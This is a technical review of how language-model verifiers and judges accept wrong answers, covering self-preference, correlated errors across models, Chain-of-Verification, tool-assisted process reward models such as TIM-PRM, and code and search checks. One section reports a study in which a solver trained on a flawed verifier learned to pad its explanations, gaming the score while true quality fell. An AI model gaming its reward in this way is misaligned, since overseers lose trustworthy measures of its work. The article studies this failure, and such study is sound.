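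Stronger models are worse at catching their own errors, and Lu and colleagues suggest this is because these models already check their work while solving. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek's models, but in only 1% to 2% from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5. The errors that remain after such checking are the ones the model can't easily detect, so a second check by the same model catches few of them. A model's FAR on its own errors may therefore rise because the errors are harder to catch, even if the verifier hasn't become worse.

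Judges that choose between two answers show similar results. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that stronger models were more likely to prefer their own wrong answer to another model's right one. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 was a more accurate judge overall than Llama 4 Scout, but less accurate when its own answer was wrong.

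Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, repeated both experiments and two others with a control. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with a different model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge still picked the wrong answer, a preference for its own work couldn't be the reason. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance. On one dataset, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own worse answer 39% of the time, only 7 percentage points more often than it chose another model's equally poor answer.

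VeriMap is less exposed to this objection because its statistical model allows for how readily each verifier accepts wrong answers to each question. Still, Roytburg and colleagues show that most of what looks like favouritism in text judges comes from their difficulty with the question. The practical problem is much the same for someone who relies on the verdict, because the judge is least reliable on the questions it can't answer itself.

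### What an independent check adds

Suppose 70% of candidates are right and a verifier accepts 90% of the right ones. Out of 100 candidates, it accepts 63 right ones. With VeriMap's FAR of 0.71, it also accepts about 21 of the 30 wrong ones, so an accepted candidate is right 75% of the time, hardly better than the 70% without a verifier. With a FAR of 0.2, it accepts only 6 wrong ones, and an accepted candidate is right 91% of the time.

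A second check can lower the FAR only if it makes different mistakes from the first. For example, a candidate might have to pass two checks that each accept 30% of wrong candidates. If their errors are independent, 9% of wrong candidates pass both (0.3 × 0.3), but if both checks accept the same wrong candidates, 30% pass, as with one check.

Real pairs of models fall in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of wrong candidates that both checks accept:

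p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two false acceptance rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. In one experiment, 15 open models judged the same true and false statements, and linear probes also extracted verdicts from the models' internal activations. With one type of probe, ρ averaged 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families.

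For two checks that each have a FAR of 0.3, these correlations mean that 16.6% or 14.5% of wrong candidates pass both. Improving one of the checks would help more than lowering the correlation. If its FAR fell to 0.2 while ρ stayed at 0.36, 12.6% would pass both. In the experiment itself, pairing models from different families changed the share of false statements that both accepted by less than one percentage point. The share fell slightly with one type of probe and rose with another.

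This seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that verifiers from another family helped most. But their verifiers judged the solver's own solutions, whereas Gorbett and colleagues used fixed statements that neither model had written. A verifier from another family probably avoids much of the own-error dependence, but it still makes the mistakes that most models make.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often agree on the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one of the 15 had the right answer.

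Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. By a standard formula for correlated votes, the panel carried as much information as about two independent judges. The answer counted as correct was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

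Stronger models also share errors. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave competition mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%), more than twice the rate expected from the correlations between pairs of models. A few of these failures may come from errors in the benchmark's answer key, which would cause correct answers to be marked wrong.

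Errors that every checker misses put a limit on what more checkers can do. Gutiérrez (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, models this with a shared blind spot. If a share α of claims is wrong, a share c of those errors is invisible to every critic of a given kind, and each of m critics independently catches a share s of the rest, then the share of claims that are still wrong after review is

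α[c + (1 − c)(1 − s)ᵐ]

Suppose that 30% of claims are wrong, the critics can't see 40% of those errors, each critic catches 70% of the others, and every error caught is repaired or rejected. One critic reduces the share of wrong claims from 30% to 17.4%, and three reduce it to 12.5%, but adding more can't bring it below 12%. Catching the errors that critics can't see takes new evidence, a tool, a formal check or a person with different knowledge.

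### False acceptance in correction loops and training

Jin and colleagues also ran a five-turn loop in which the solver answered again after seeing the verifier's verdict and explanation. Depending on the dataset, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers ended up wrong but accepted by the verifier, and only 1.5% to 5.9% ended up correct. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%.

Most of the wrong answers would probably have stayed wrong even without the verifier's feedback, because the models had corrected only about 8% of their mistakes when they answered again with the candidate hidden. But accuracy fell, so the loop also turned some right answers into wrong ones. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it calls for "a corrected answer" from the solver whatever the verdict was.

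When Jin and colleagues put MirageCheck, their repaired verifier, into the loop, the share of initially wrong cases with at least one false acceptance fell from 87.7% to 42.7%. Final accuracy was 41.3%, almost the same as the initial accuracy. The better verifier prevented the damage but couldn't supply knowledge that the solver lacked.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* found that solvers exploit verifiers that accept too much during training. It measured the harm with a task in which a model explains why an access policy allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved, and the model has to cite the ones that determined the decision. A program can identify these features exactly, so the experimenters could track the true quality of the explanations while training on a flawed score.

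The solver started with a true score of 0.731 out of 1, and training on the exact score raised it to 0.871. Training instead on a flawed verifier, which checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, taught the solver to pad its explanations. In one case it cited eight features where three were decisive. The verifier's score rose to 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. Training on another verifier, which checked for missing features but not for superfluous ones, had the same effect.

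One verifier that scored explanations too low was missing a rule of the policy but still ranked good explanations above bad ones, and the solver's true score reached 0.84 to 0.875 across two runs. But random errors that lowered the scores could do serious harm. When the verifier misread each feature with a probability of 15% or 30%, the true score ended between 0.64 and 0.68, about as low as with the padding. Pessimistic verifiers are still preferable at equal quality, because optimistic verifiers did about 2.3 times as much damage for the same amount of misranking.

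In a replication with different software, training on the verifier that rewarded padding also lowered the true score, but only by between 0.02 and 0.10 points, compared with about 0.22 in the original runs. The paper leaves this difference unexplained. The optimistic verifiers were also simple formulas, not models that make the same mistakes as the solver. But a verifier that shares the solver's mistakes is optimistic about them, so training on it could plausibly reinforce them.

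## Asking an outside source a question that leaves out the claim

One way to keep a solution's text from swaying its verifier is to send an open question to a source that hasn't seen the claim, then compare the reply with the claim. Kuang and colleagues call this independent question asking.

### Chain-of-Verification

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, applied the idea to a single language model with no tools. The model drafts an answer, writes questions to check its facts, answers those questions, and then revises the draft. In one example, the request is for politicians born in New York, and the draft includes Hillary Clinton. The model then asks "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", answers Chicago, and removes her from the final list.

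The versions of the method differ in what the prompt contains when the model answers the checking questions. In the joint version, the model writes the questions and answers in one go, with the draft in the prompt. In the two-step version, it answers the questions from a new prompt that leaves out the draft. The factored version gives each question its own prompt, so the answers can't influence one another either. The table shows results for Llama 65B, an open model from 2023, on two kinds of list and on short biographies, which an automated fact-checker scored out of 100.

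| Version | Correct names, people by birthplace | Correct names, Wikipedia categories | Biography score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 17% | 12% | 55.9 |
| Joint | 29% | 15% | 60.8 |
| Two-step | 36% | 21% | not tested |
| Factored | 32% | 22% | 63.7 |
| Factored, with a separate comparison | not tested | not tested | 71.4 |

Hiding the draft helped on all three tasks and also made the lists shorter. On the birthplace lists, the two-step version cut wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68 per list and right names from 0.59 to 0.38.

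The largest gain on biographies came in the last version, from an extra prompt that has the model compare each answer with the draft and state whether they conflict. This added 7.7 points, while hiding the draft had added 2.9. The answers to the checking questions apparently contained many of the right facts, but without the extra prompt the model often failed to use them when it revised the text.

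These results look better than those of Jin and colleagues, whose models mostly repeated their errors about medical images when the candidate answer was hidden. This is probably because Jin and colleagues asked the original question again, whereas Chain-of-Verification asks a new and easier one. On the birthplace lists, only about 17% of the names in Llama's drafts were right, but the model answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly.

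Dhuliawala and colleagues also compared open questions with yes/no questions that contain the fact under test. On the category lists, the factored version got 22% of names correct with open questions and 19% with yes/no questions. With the draft in view, the figure was 15% for both. The three-point gap fits the theory, but it is weak evidence because the test had only 55 lists with a few names each.

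Hiding the draft from the model doesn't give it knowledge it lacks. Llama's checked biographies scored higher overall than those of PerplexityAI, a search-based system, but PerplexityAI did better on very rare facts. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) similarly says that in engineering, a model that checks itself without outside data may confirm its own wrong answers.

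### How TIM-PRM checks a step

TIM-PRM, the verifier that Kuang and colleagues built for problems with images, sends its questions to a separate model. The verifier is a Qwen3-VL model with 2 or 8 billion parameters, and the separate model, which it uses as a tool, is Qwen3-VL-30B, a larger vision-language model from the same series. TIM-PRM checks each step of a solution in up to five parts.

1. Plan: the verifier writes down what it needs to check, which can be a reading of the image, a piece of knowledge or the logic.
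2. Tool call: if the plan calls for it, the verifier writes one or more questions about the image.
3. Tool response: the software pauses the verifier, sends the image and the questions to the tool, and pastes the reply into the verifier's text.
4. Analysis: the verifier compares the reply with the step.
5. Verdict: the verifier labels the step correct, neutral or incorrect.

Kuang and colleagues write the third part as

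z_resp = Tool(I, q)

where z_resp is the reply, I is the image and q is the question. The step itself isn't among the inputs, so the solver's claim can reach the tool only through q.

The method requires the question q to be independent of whether the claim is true. Taken literally, this would allow leading questions, because a verifier could ask "Is this claim true?" about every claim, true or false. Requiring the verifier to send the same question whatever value the step gives is stricter and fits the method's purpose better. The question still has to depend on the subject of the step, or the tool couldn't find the relevant information.

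The heatmap check described earlier, in which the step adds 119, 177, 116 and 159 to get 571, meets the stricter condition. The verifier asks what the sales were in Stores A, B, C and D, and it could have asked the same question if the solver had written different numbers.

Suppose the solver had misread 177 as 117. Its step would then read 119 + 117 + 116 + 159 = 511. The arithmetic is correct, so a calculator wouldn't expose the misreading. A leading question would ask the tool whether the four figures are 119, 117, 116 and 159. Because three are right and the fourth is close, a tool that tends to agree will answer yes. The open question doesn't mention 117. If the tool reads the heatmap correctly, it returns 177, and the verifier can see that this differs from the solver's figure.

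An open question can lead the verifier to reject a correct step, which wouldn't happen if the tool simply agreed with every claim. If the tool reads each of the four figures correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all four right only 81% of the time. In the other 19% of cases, its answer conflicts with the correct step, and the verifier may reject the step.

An open question can also pass on a false assumption. If the solver had invented a Store E, the question "What were the sales in Store E?" would contain no number but still imply that the store exists.

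Bias can enter even earlier, by affecting whether the verifier sends a question at all. The prompt that Kuang and colleagues print gives the verifier the whole solution, including the final answer, and tells it to use the tool when it is unsure. If the verifier accepts a false claim on reading it, it may therefore never send a question about it. The prompt also doesn't tell the verifier to leave the claim out of its questions, although Kuang and colleagues say they prompted the model to ask open questions. They don't report how often its questions were open.

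### How easily a leading question misleads a vision model

Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026), in *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, tested vision-language models with misleading questions about 250 figures from scientific papers. One type of question assumes a number that is 20% to 30% away from the true one. For example, where a chart shows that a method made 14 factual errors, the question states that it made about 20 and asks how this compares with another method. A model scores 1 for rejecting the number, 0.5 for hedging and 0 for accepting it.

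Qwen3-VL-30B averaged 0.37 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.91. When the question assumed a part of the chart that didn't exist, as in the Store E example, Qwen3-VL-30B scored only 0.23. TIM-PRM's tool therefore seems to belong to a group of models that leading questions can badly mislead.

These scores probably overstate the danger for a verifier, because the model was asked to build on the false number, not to check it. Qwen3-VL-30B also answered fewer than half of the ordinary questions about these charts correctly, so it may sometimes have accepted a false number because it couldn't read the true one.

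Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, added a single false sentence to each question, such as a wrong colour for a bathroom wall. They dealt with the second problem by keeping only questions that each model answered correctly without the false sentence. When the sentence was in the user's prompt, the reasoning variant of Qwen3-VL-30B still correctly answered 97% of mathematics problems that it had to read from an image of the page and 89% of chart questions, but only 34% of questions about everyday scenes.

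Lyu and colleagues suggest that a false value in a chart or equation contradicts the printed evidence and often leads to an odd result, whereas a wrong colour is as plausible as the right one. VisualProcessBench, the benchmark for TIM-PRM, draws mostly on mathematics problems with diagrams, so open questions may help less there than with photographs.

Kumar (2026), in *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering*, compared checks that state the claim with checks that hide it, though on a very small scale. A language model made 40 claims about a ten-minute animated film, each tied to a moment in the film. Kumar first showed a vision model with 2 billion parameters the relevant frame and asked whether the frame supported the claim. The vision model approved all 40 claims, including one that the car in the film is blue, even though the film has no car.

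Kumar then had the vision model describe each frame without seeing the claim, and had a language model compare the description with the claim. The language model rejected all 40 claims with a strict prompt and none with a more lenient one. Under the strict prompt, it rejected one claim because the claim mentioned a squirrel and the description mentioned a "squirrel character".

The check worked only when Kumar replaced the language model with a small classifier trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The classifier rejected 11 of the 14 claims that came from questions with a false premise, and none of the 19 that came from ordinary questions. Kumar inspected the other three claims from false-premise questions and found that they were true. Another of his tables gives a rejection rate of 68% for this classifier, but his detailed results show 12 rejections out of 40, so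 the exact figures are uncertain.

Like the biography results, Kumar's test suggests that the comparison matters as much as hiding the claim. A general description may leave out the fact in question. In 7 of the 11 rejections, the description failed to support the claim but didn't contradict it. A targeted question avoids this problem, but only if the verifier can write one without revealing the claim.

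### Training and results

Kuang and colleagues built TIM-PRM's training data from about 20,100 solutions in VisualPRM's training data. Qwen3-VL-30B, which also serves as the tool, wrote a complete check of each solution. They kept the roughly 13,000 checks that had the right format and whose labels agreed with those from rollouts.

This filter removes a check if the teacher model accepted a false claim and the rollouts exposed the error. But if the rollouts also miss the error, the check stays in the training data and trains the verifier to accept steps with similar errors.

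Most of the steps in this data are correct, so a verifier could do well in training by accepting nearly everything. To counter this, Kuang and colleagues gave more weight to solutions with at least one wrong step. The verifier learns by minimizing

L = −E₊[log P(τ)] − w · E₋[log P(τ)]

Here τ is a check from the training data, including its verdicts, and P(τ) is the probability the verifier assigns to that text. E₊ is the average over solutions without a wrong step, and E₋ is the average over solutions with one. The best results came with w = 10, which makes the penalty for failing to reproduce the check of a flawed solution ten times what it would be at w = 1.

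The next table compares TIM-PRM with the models it started from and with two scalar PRMs for images. First-error F1 measures how well a model identifies the first incorrect step.

| Verifier | Macro F1 | First-error F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B before training | 51.1 | 6.0 |
| TIM-PRM-2B | 60.3 | 23.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B before training | 61.1 | 17.2 |
| TIM-PRM-8B | 61.7 | 26.4 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 55.9 | 9.9 |
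| MM-PRM-8B | 55.5 | 14.4 |

Kuang and colleagues emphasize that TIM-PRM-8B beats much larger models, including Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which scores 60.5 in macro F1. But Qwen3-VL-8B already beat them without the training or the tool, which together added only 0.6 points. Macro F1 rose on four of the benchmark's five sources but fell from 61.7 to 58.3 on MathVision problems, which account for a quarter of the benchmark's solutions.

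The gain in finding the first error is much larger, at 9.2 points for the 8B model. It also holds on MathVision, where the score rose from 18.2 to 26.2. TIM-PRM-8B is clearly better than its base model at finding the first error, but it is still far from reliable.

Comparisons with rival models are less certain, because papers score this benchmark differently. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), for example, gives each model the cutoff that maximizes its F1. Only some papers count neutral steps, which make up about a tenth of all steps according to the figures in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026). VisualPRM scores higher in another paper, which would put it slightly ahead of TIM-PRM-8B. The comparison with the base models is more reliable, because Kuang and colleagues ran all the models in it themselves.

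### Whether the open question causes the gain

Kuang and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to asking questions independently, which they say separates perception from the solver's text. They report no run with leading questions and none with the tool removed, so their results don't isolate this effect. Several other parts of the method could explain the gain.

The extra weight on flawed solutions is the best documented. This experiment's scores match those of the 2B verifier. With the same tool throughout, its macro F1 rose steadily from 56.7 with equal weights to 60.3 as w increased to 10. So 3.6 of the 9.2 points it gained over its base model came from the weighting. Kuang and colleagues don't report acceptance rates, so the change in sensitivity (d′) is unknown, and the weighting may only have made the verifier stricter.

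The other 5.6 points came from training and the tool combined. Training alone may account for much of this, because the 2B model learned to imitate the checks of a model fifteen times its size. Lyu and colleagues trained InternVL3.5-8B, without any tool, on examples in which its reasoning starts with a false statement about an image, checks it against the image and corrects it. On new items with a false statement, the share of correct answers rose from 61% to 88%. After training on a control set with the same items but no false statements, it rose only to 70%.

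If TIM-PRM's advantage came from using a tool with better vision than the verifier, a stronger tool should help more. Kuang and colleagues tested this with the 2B verifier. Macro F1 was 58.6 with a 2B tool, 60.7 with an 8B one and 60.3 with the 30B one. The largest tool did slightly worse than the middle one, although the researchers describe the results as consistent improvement with scale.

The 2B tool is the same model that the verifier started from, so it probably provides little information that the verifier couldn't get by itself. With it, the verifier still scored 7.5 points above its untrained base. The gain could come from hiding the claim or from the training, because in either case a weak tool should be nearly as good as a strong one.

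The tool may also help by turning part of the image into text. Lyu and colleagues planted false statements at the start of models' own reasoning and compared two kinds of evidence, the image and an accurate written description. On questions about everyday scenes, Qwen3-VL-30B overcame the false statement 65% of the time with the image and 96% with the description. For charts, the shares were 81% and 93%. A verifier may therefore detect a conflict more easily when a tool has described the figure in words, even if the tool was given the claim, as long as it answered correctly.

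TIM-PRM-8B calls the tool on only about a fifth of steps, so the tool can't have had much direct influence on most verdicts. The model calls it no more often on wrong steps than on correct ones. The tool also answers only questions about the image, so it offers little help with errors in algebra or logic.

Finally, the verifier, its teacher and the tool all belong to the Qwen3-VL series and may misread the same figures. The solver can share these errors, since QvQ-72B, another Qwen model, wrote 825 of the benchmark's 2,866 solutions. The rest came from models by OpenAI, Anthropic and the InternVL team. If shared errors matter, TIM-PRM should accept more wrong steps from QvQ than from solvers of similar ability, but Kuang and colleagues don't break down their results by solver.

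### An experiment that would isolate the open question

A better test would keep the verifier, the image and the tool fixed and vary only the information the tool receives about the claim. It would start with true and false versions of steps that report something visible in an image. In the heatmap example, the true step has 177 and a total of 571, and the false one has 117 and a total of 511. The arithmetic is right in both, so the verifier can tell them apart only by checking the image. The test would then use the false step in these conditions.

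| Condition | What the tool receives with the image |
|---|---|
| No tool | Nothing |
| Open question | "What were the sales in Store B?" |
| Open question, claim in view | "A solution gives the sales in Store B as 117. What were they?" |
| Leading question | "Were the sales in Store B 117?" |

The two open questions differ only in whether the tool receives the claim, so comparing them measures the effect of hiding it. The last two conditions both reveal the claim and differ in the form of the question. A script should write the questions, because a verifier that has read the step might phrase them differently for true and false claims. A separate run could let the verifier write its own questions, once with the number visible and once with it masked, to measure how much of the claim gets into them.

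Training could also bias the comparison, because a verifier trained only on open questions would be at a disadvantage with leading ones. The experimenters could use an untrained model in every condition, or train one verifier per condition on the same solutions with the same value of w. They could also include a verifier trained without a tool to measure how much training contributes by itself.

It would also help to ask the tool each question beforehand without the claim, as in Lyu and colleagues' study. When the tool reads the figure correctly in this test, any additional false acceptances with the leading question come from revealing the claim. Hiding the claim can't help when the tool makes the same mistake as the solver, and those cases reflect shared error instead.

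The results should include the acceptance rates for both true and false claims, because a drop in false acceptances alone could come from either a smaller bias or a stricter threshold. If hiding the claim removes a bias, the false acceptance rate should fall much more than the true acceptance rate, and d′ should rise. The true acceptance rate may still drop a little, because a tool that accepts every claim also accepts all the true ones.

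Such an experiment would be fairly small. By the usual standards of statistical power, it would need about 300 incorrect steps per condition to detect a drop in the false acceptance rate from 30% to 20%. VisualProcessBench contains 7,691 incorrect steps, though only some of them misread the image.

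## Checking steps with code, search and formal logic

A vision model can describe what a figure shows, but verifiers need other tools to check whether an equation holds, a historical claim is true or a conclusion follows from its premises. Gou, Shao and colleagues built an early system that uses such tools, *CRITIC* (2023). In CRITIC, a language model drafts an answer, tests it with a tool such as a search engine or a code interpreter, writes a critique based on the result, and revises the answer.

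A model or other software first translates a reasoning step into a program, a search query or a formula. The tool works only from that translation, which can still contain the solver's mistake.

| Tool | Errors it can expose | How a step becomes a query | How the error can carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code interpreter | Wrong arithmetic, algebra or counting | The verifier writes a program that tests the step | The program adopts the solver's reading of the problem |
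| Search engine | False facts, invented citations | The verifier writes a query, or software sends the question and solution as they are | The query contains the claim and finds pages that echo it |
| Equation checker | Equations whose two sides differ | Software copies the equation out of the text | The equation is true but answers the wrong question |
| Proof assistant | Conclusions that don't follow from the premises | A model rewrites the step as a formal statement | The formal statement contains a false premise or loses a condition |

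### Running code

Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025), in *T1*, studied very small language models, with 1 billion parameters or fewer, that check their own solutions. For mathematics, the model writes a program that tests the solution's calculations. The filter f is 1 if the solution passes and 0 if it fails. A second copy of the model, trained as an ordinary verifier, gives the solution a score r. The system then prefers the solution with the highest value of

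f(x, y) × r(x, y)

where x is the problem and y the solution. A solution that fails the program scores zero, however convincing it looks. One that passes keeps the score it already had, so the filter does nothing about a persuasive solution whose arithmetic is correct.

Kang and colleagues justify the tool on the grounds that it reduces how much a model must memorize. There are about 2M³ equations of the form a + b = c with a and b below some limit M, or 2 billion for numbers below 1,000. They argue that a model without a calculator must store an amount of information proportional to M³ to judge nearly all of them correctly, while a model with one needs to store none.

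The first half of this argument fits a model that learns sums as a table. A model whose weights already contain a working procedure for addition wouldn't need the table either. The second half assumes that the tool's verdict is always right, which requires the model to always send it the right equation. This assumption is harmless for a + b = c, where the equation is the query, but in a word problem the model first has to work out which numbers to add, so it may send the wrong equation.

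The filter still helped. On MATH-500, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that used the filter to choose among 64 of its own solutions did better than an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that answered once. Adding the filter to a generative verifier raised accuracy on competition problems by 5.2 points for a 1-billion-parameter verifier and by 4.0 points for an 8-billion-parameter one, even though a 1-billion-parameter model wrote the programs in both cases. Accuracy dropped on geometry and on the hardest problems, probably because arithmetic accounts for less of their difficulty.

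A faulty program can also throw out a correct solution, and nothing later in the system brings it back. Kang and colleagues analyze a simplified case in which half of all solutions are right and the verifier gives each a score of 0 or 1. With many solutions to choose from, the chance of picking a right one approaches

TAR / (TAR + FAR)

where TAR and FAR are the true and false acceptance rates. A filter that cuts the FAR from 0.6 to 0.2, with the TAR steady at 0.9, raises this chance from 60% to 82%. If faulty programs also push the TAR down to 0.6, the chance is only 75%. The theorem in *T1* holds the TAR fixed, so it leaves this cost out.

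T1 tests a solution as a whole, whereas Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPRM*, trained a generative verifier that runs code for every step. It writes an analysis of the step, then a Python script to test it, and gives its verdict after reading the script's output. They switched off parts of this procedure in a 7-billion-parameter verifier and measured its F1 on ProcessBench, taking a majority vote over eight attempts.

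| What the verifier writes before its verdict | F1 |
|---|---|
| Code, not run | 61.5 |
| Code, run | 66.5 |
| Analysis | 79.3 |
| Analysis and code, not run | 79.9 |
| Analysis and code, run | 80.5 |

Running the code adds 5 points when there is no written analysis but only 0.6 when there is one. The vote may hide some of the benefit, because code is best at catching slips in calculation, which tend to differ from one attempt to the next and so cancel out anyway. A script written straight after an analysis also probably tests mostly what the analysis already covered.

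*AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a somewhat larger effect. Its 4-billion-parameter verifier works over several turns. It first lists what it needs to check, without judging anything. It then works through the list, running up to three Python programs, and finally reviews the results and gives a verdict. It does this twice, once forward from the premises and once backward from the final answer to the conditions in the problem. The table shows the accuracy of the answers it picked from 128 solutions per problem, on MATH-500 and on problems from China's university entrance exam.

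| Verifier | MATH-500 | Entrance exam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 72.4 | 51.9 |
| Planned checks without code | 77.4 | 55.1 |
| Planned checks with code | 79.0 | 57.4 |

Most of the gain comes without any tool. Code accounts for about a quarter of it on MATH-500 and about two-fifths on the entrance exam, but the split isn't stable. With only 32 solutions per exam problem, the version without code did no better than the base model, and the whole 2.3-point gain came from code. As with other best-of-N results, these figures measure only how well the verifier picks right answers.

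The verifier's records also hint at why code doesn't help more. In at least half of the cases where its verdict was wrong, the verifier had run no program. When it did run programs in those cases, 87% of them finished without an error, about the same as the 88% for correct verdicts. So crashes explain few of the wrong verdicts. In most cases, the verifier either ran no program or ran a working one that tested something other than the mistake.

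### A program that repeats the misreading

Suppose a solver must find the probability of getting at most two heads in five tosses of a fair coin. The solver misreads "at most" as "at least" and writes two steps.

1. The cases that count are 2, 3, 4 and 5 heads, which make up 10 + 10 + 5 + 1 = 26 of the 32 possible sequences.
2. The probability is therefore 26/32 = 13/16.

The first step is wrong. The cases that count are 0, 1 and 2 heads, which make up 1 + 5 + 10 = 16 sequences, so the probability is 1/2.

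A verifier that has just read the first step might test it with this line of Python, which adds up the number of ways to get 2, 3, 4 and 5 heads:

`sum(comb(5, k) for k in range(2, 6))`

The result is 26, and the verifier accepts the step. A more thorough program that listed all 32 sequences and counted those with two or more heads would also return 26. That program doesn't depend on the solver's arithmetic, but it still depends on the solver's misreading of the problem.

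A better query starts from the problem. A model that hasn't seen the solution translates the condition into code and applies it to every sequence, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails:

`sum(1 for s in product([0, 1], repeat=5) if sum(s) <= 2)`

This returns 16, not 26, so the verifier can tell that the solution went wrong at the first step, not only that the final answer is wrong.

*BiVerify* (2026) uses a rule that leads to queries of this kind. A claim passes only if it holds in every case that satisfies the problem's conditions and the claims already verified. A run of five tails satisfies the condition "at most two heads", but it isn't among the solver's cases, so the first step fails. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) describes a similar check, in which the verifier rebuilds the equation from the problem and compares it with the solution. The paper suggests that a program could do this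 for many mathematics problems.

A model still has to translate the words into code. If it also reads "at most" as "at least", it will write `>= 2` in the second program and get 26 again. Asking about a single case may help, for much the same reason that Chain-of-Verification's narrow questions did. "Does a run of five tails count?" is easier than the original problem, and a model that misread the condition once may well answer it correctly.

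### Searching for evidence

Code can't check facts such as where someone was born, so for questions that depend on them, Kang and colleagues replaced the code interpreter with a keyword search of Wikipedia. The search query is the question plus the whole candidate solution, and the verifier checks the solution against the three documents the search returns.

Searching with the text of a step puts the claim under test into the query. Suppose a solution says that Hillary Clinton was born in New York. A keyword search on that sentence will favour pages that mention her and New York, such as ones about her years as a senator for the state, over a page that gives her birthplace as Chicago. A verifier that writes its own query can do the same thing by searching for "evidence that Hillary Clinton was born in New York". Either query mostly finds text that agrees with the claim or is unrelated to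 it. The query "Hillary Clinton birthplace" avoids this, and a verifier can also search for a specific alternative birthplace.

Kang and colleagues didn't compare such queries, but they tested how much document quality matters. The table shows the accuracy of the chosen answers in three subjects, with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 64 solutions per question.

| Verifier | Health | History | Economics |
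|---|---|---|---|
| PRM alone | 31.1 | 27.3 | 40.0 |
| PRM and retrieved documents | 34.1 | 32.7 | 44.7 |
| PRM and documents written by GPT-4o | 43.0 | 38.7 | 44.7 |

In health and history, better documents helped more than adding search had. Some of this gain probably comes from GPT-4o's own knowledge, because GPT-4o is a much stronger model and wrote the documents with the question in mind.

Search agents, which look things up repeatedly while they reason, leave a fuller record to check. In *Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails*, Jeon, Yoo and Lee (2026) examined 500 runs of one such agent, Search-R1, on each of three sets of questions that take several lookups. Among runs with a correct final answer, the reasoning was free of errors in 80% on the easiest set, HotpotQA, and 45% on another, 2WikiMultihopQA. Most errors were claims based on an irrelevant document or no evidence.

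The verifier GraphRail rewrites the question, the documents and the reasoning as triples of a subject, a relation and an object. The question "Where was the director of *Jaws* born?" becomes (*Jaws*, directed by, X) and (X, born in, Y), where X and Y are unknown. Software then compares the three sets of triples. A language model extracts the triples but gives no verdict, so a persuasive tone in the reasoning is unlikely to influence the result.

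Each requirement of the question gets one of six labels:

- Conflict: the reasoning and a document fill the same blank differently.
- Unsupported: the reasoning fills a blank that no document fills.
- Grounded: the reasoning and a document agree.
- Unused: a document has the fact, but the reasoning never takes it up.
- Open: the reasoning addresses the requirement without committing to a value.
- Missing: neither the documents nor the reasoning cover it.

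When GraphRail audits a finished run, it compares each claim only with documents the agent had found by that point in the run. A lucky guess therefore stays unsupported even if a later search confirms it. The audit marks a run as flawed if it finds a conflict, an unsupported claim or, at the end, a missing requirement.

Jeon and colleagues compared GraphRail with three generative verifiers that read the same question, documents and reasoning. The next table gives the results for Search-R1 on HotpotQA. The last three columns are calculated from the published precision and recall, assuming that 54.8% of the runs were flawed, as in their analysis of failures.

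| Verifier | Flawed runs caught | Share of alarms that were right | TAR | FAR | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRail (4B) | 96% | 58% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| IBM Granite (8B) | 63% | 74% | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| Self-RAG (7B) | 61% | 67% | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 56% | 83% | 0.86 | 0.44 | 1.23 |

GraphRail catches nearly all the flawed runs, but it also flags about 84% of the sound ones. GPT-4.1-mini misses many more errors but is better at telling sound runs from flawed ones. Jeon and colleagues emphasize the F6 score, which gives recall 36 times the weight of precision, and GraphRail has the highest F6 on every question set. But under the same assumption about flawed runs, a verifier that flagged every HotpotQA run would get an F6 of about 98, compared with GraphRail's 94. Such a verifier would also score higher than GraphRail on the other two question sets.

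Its diagnoses can still help as feedback. When Jeon and colleagues gave them to Search-R1 during its runs, the share of exactly correct answers on 2WikiMultihopQA rose from 38.8% to as much as 46.4%. A false alarm may do little harm if it only prompts the agent to look again. Another agent, ReAct, did slightly worse with the feedback on two of the three question sets.

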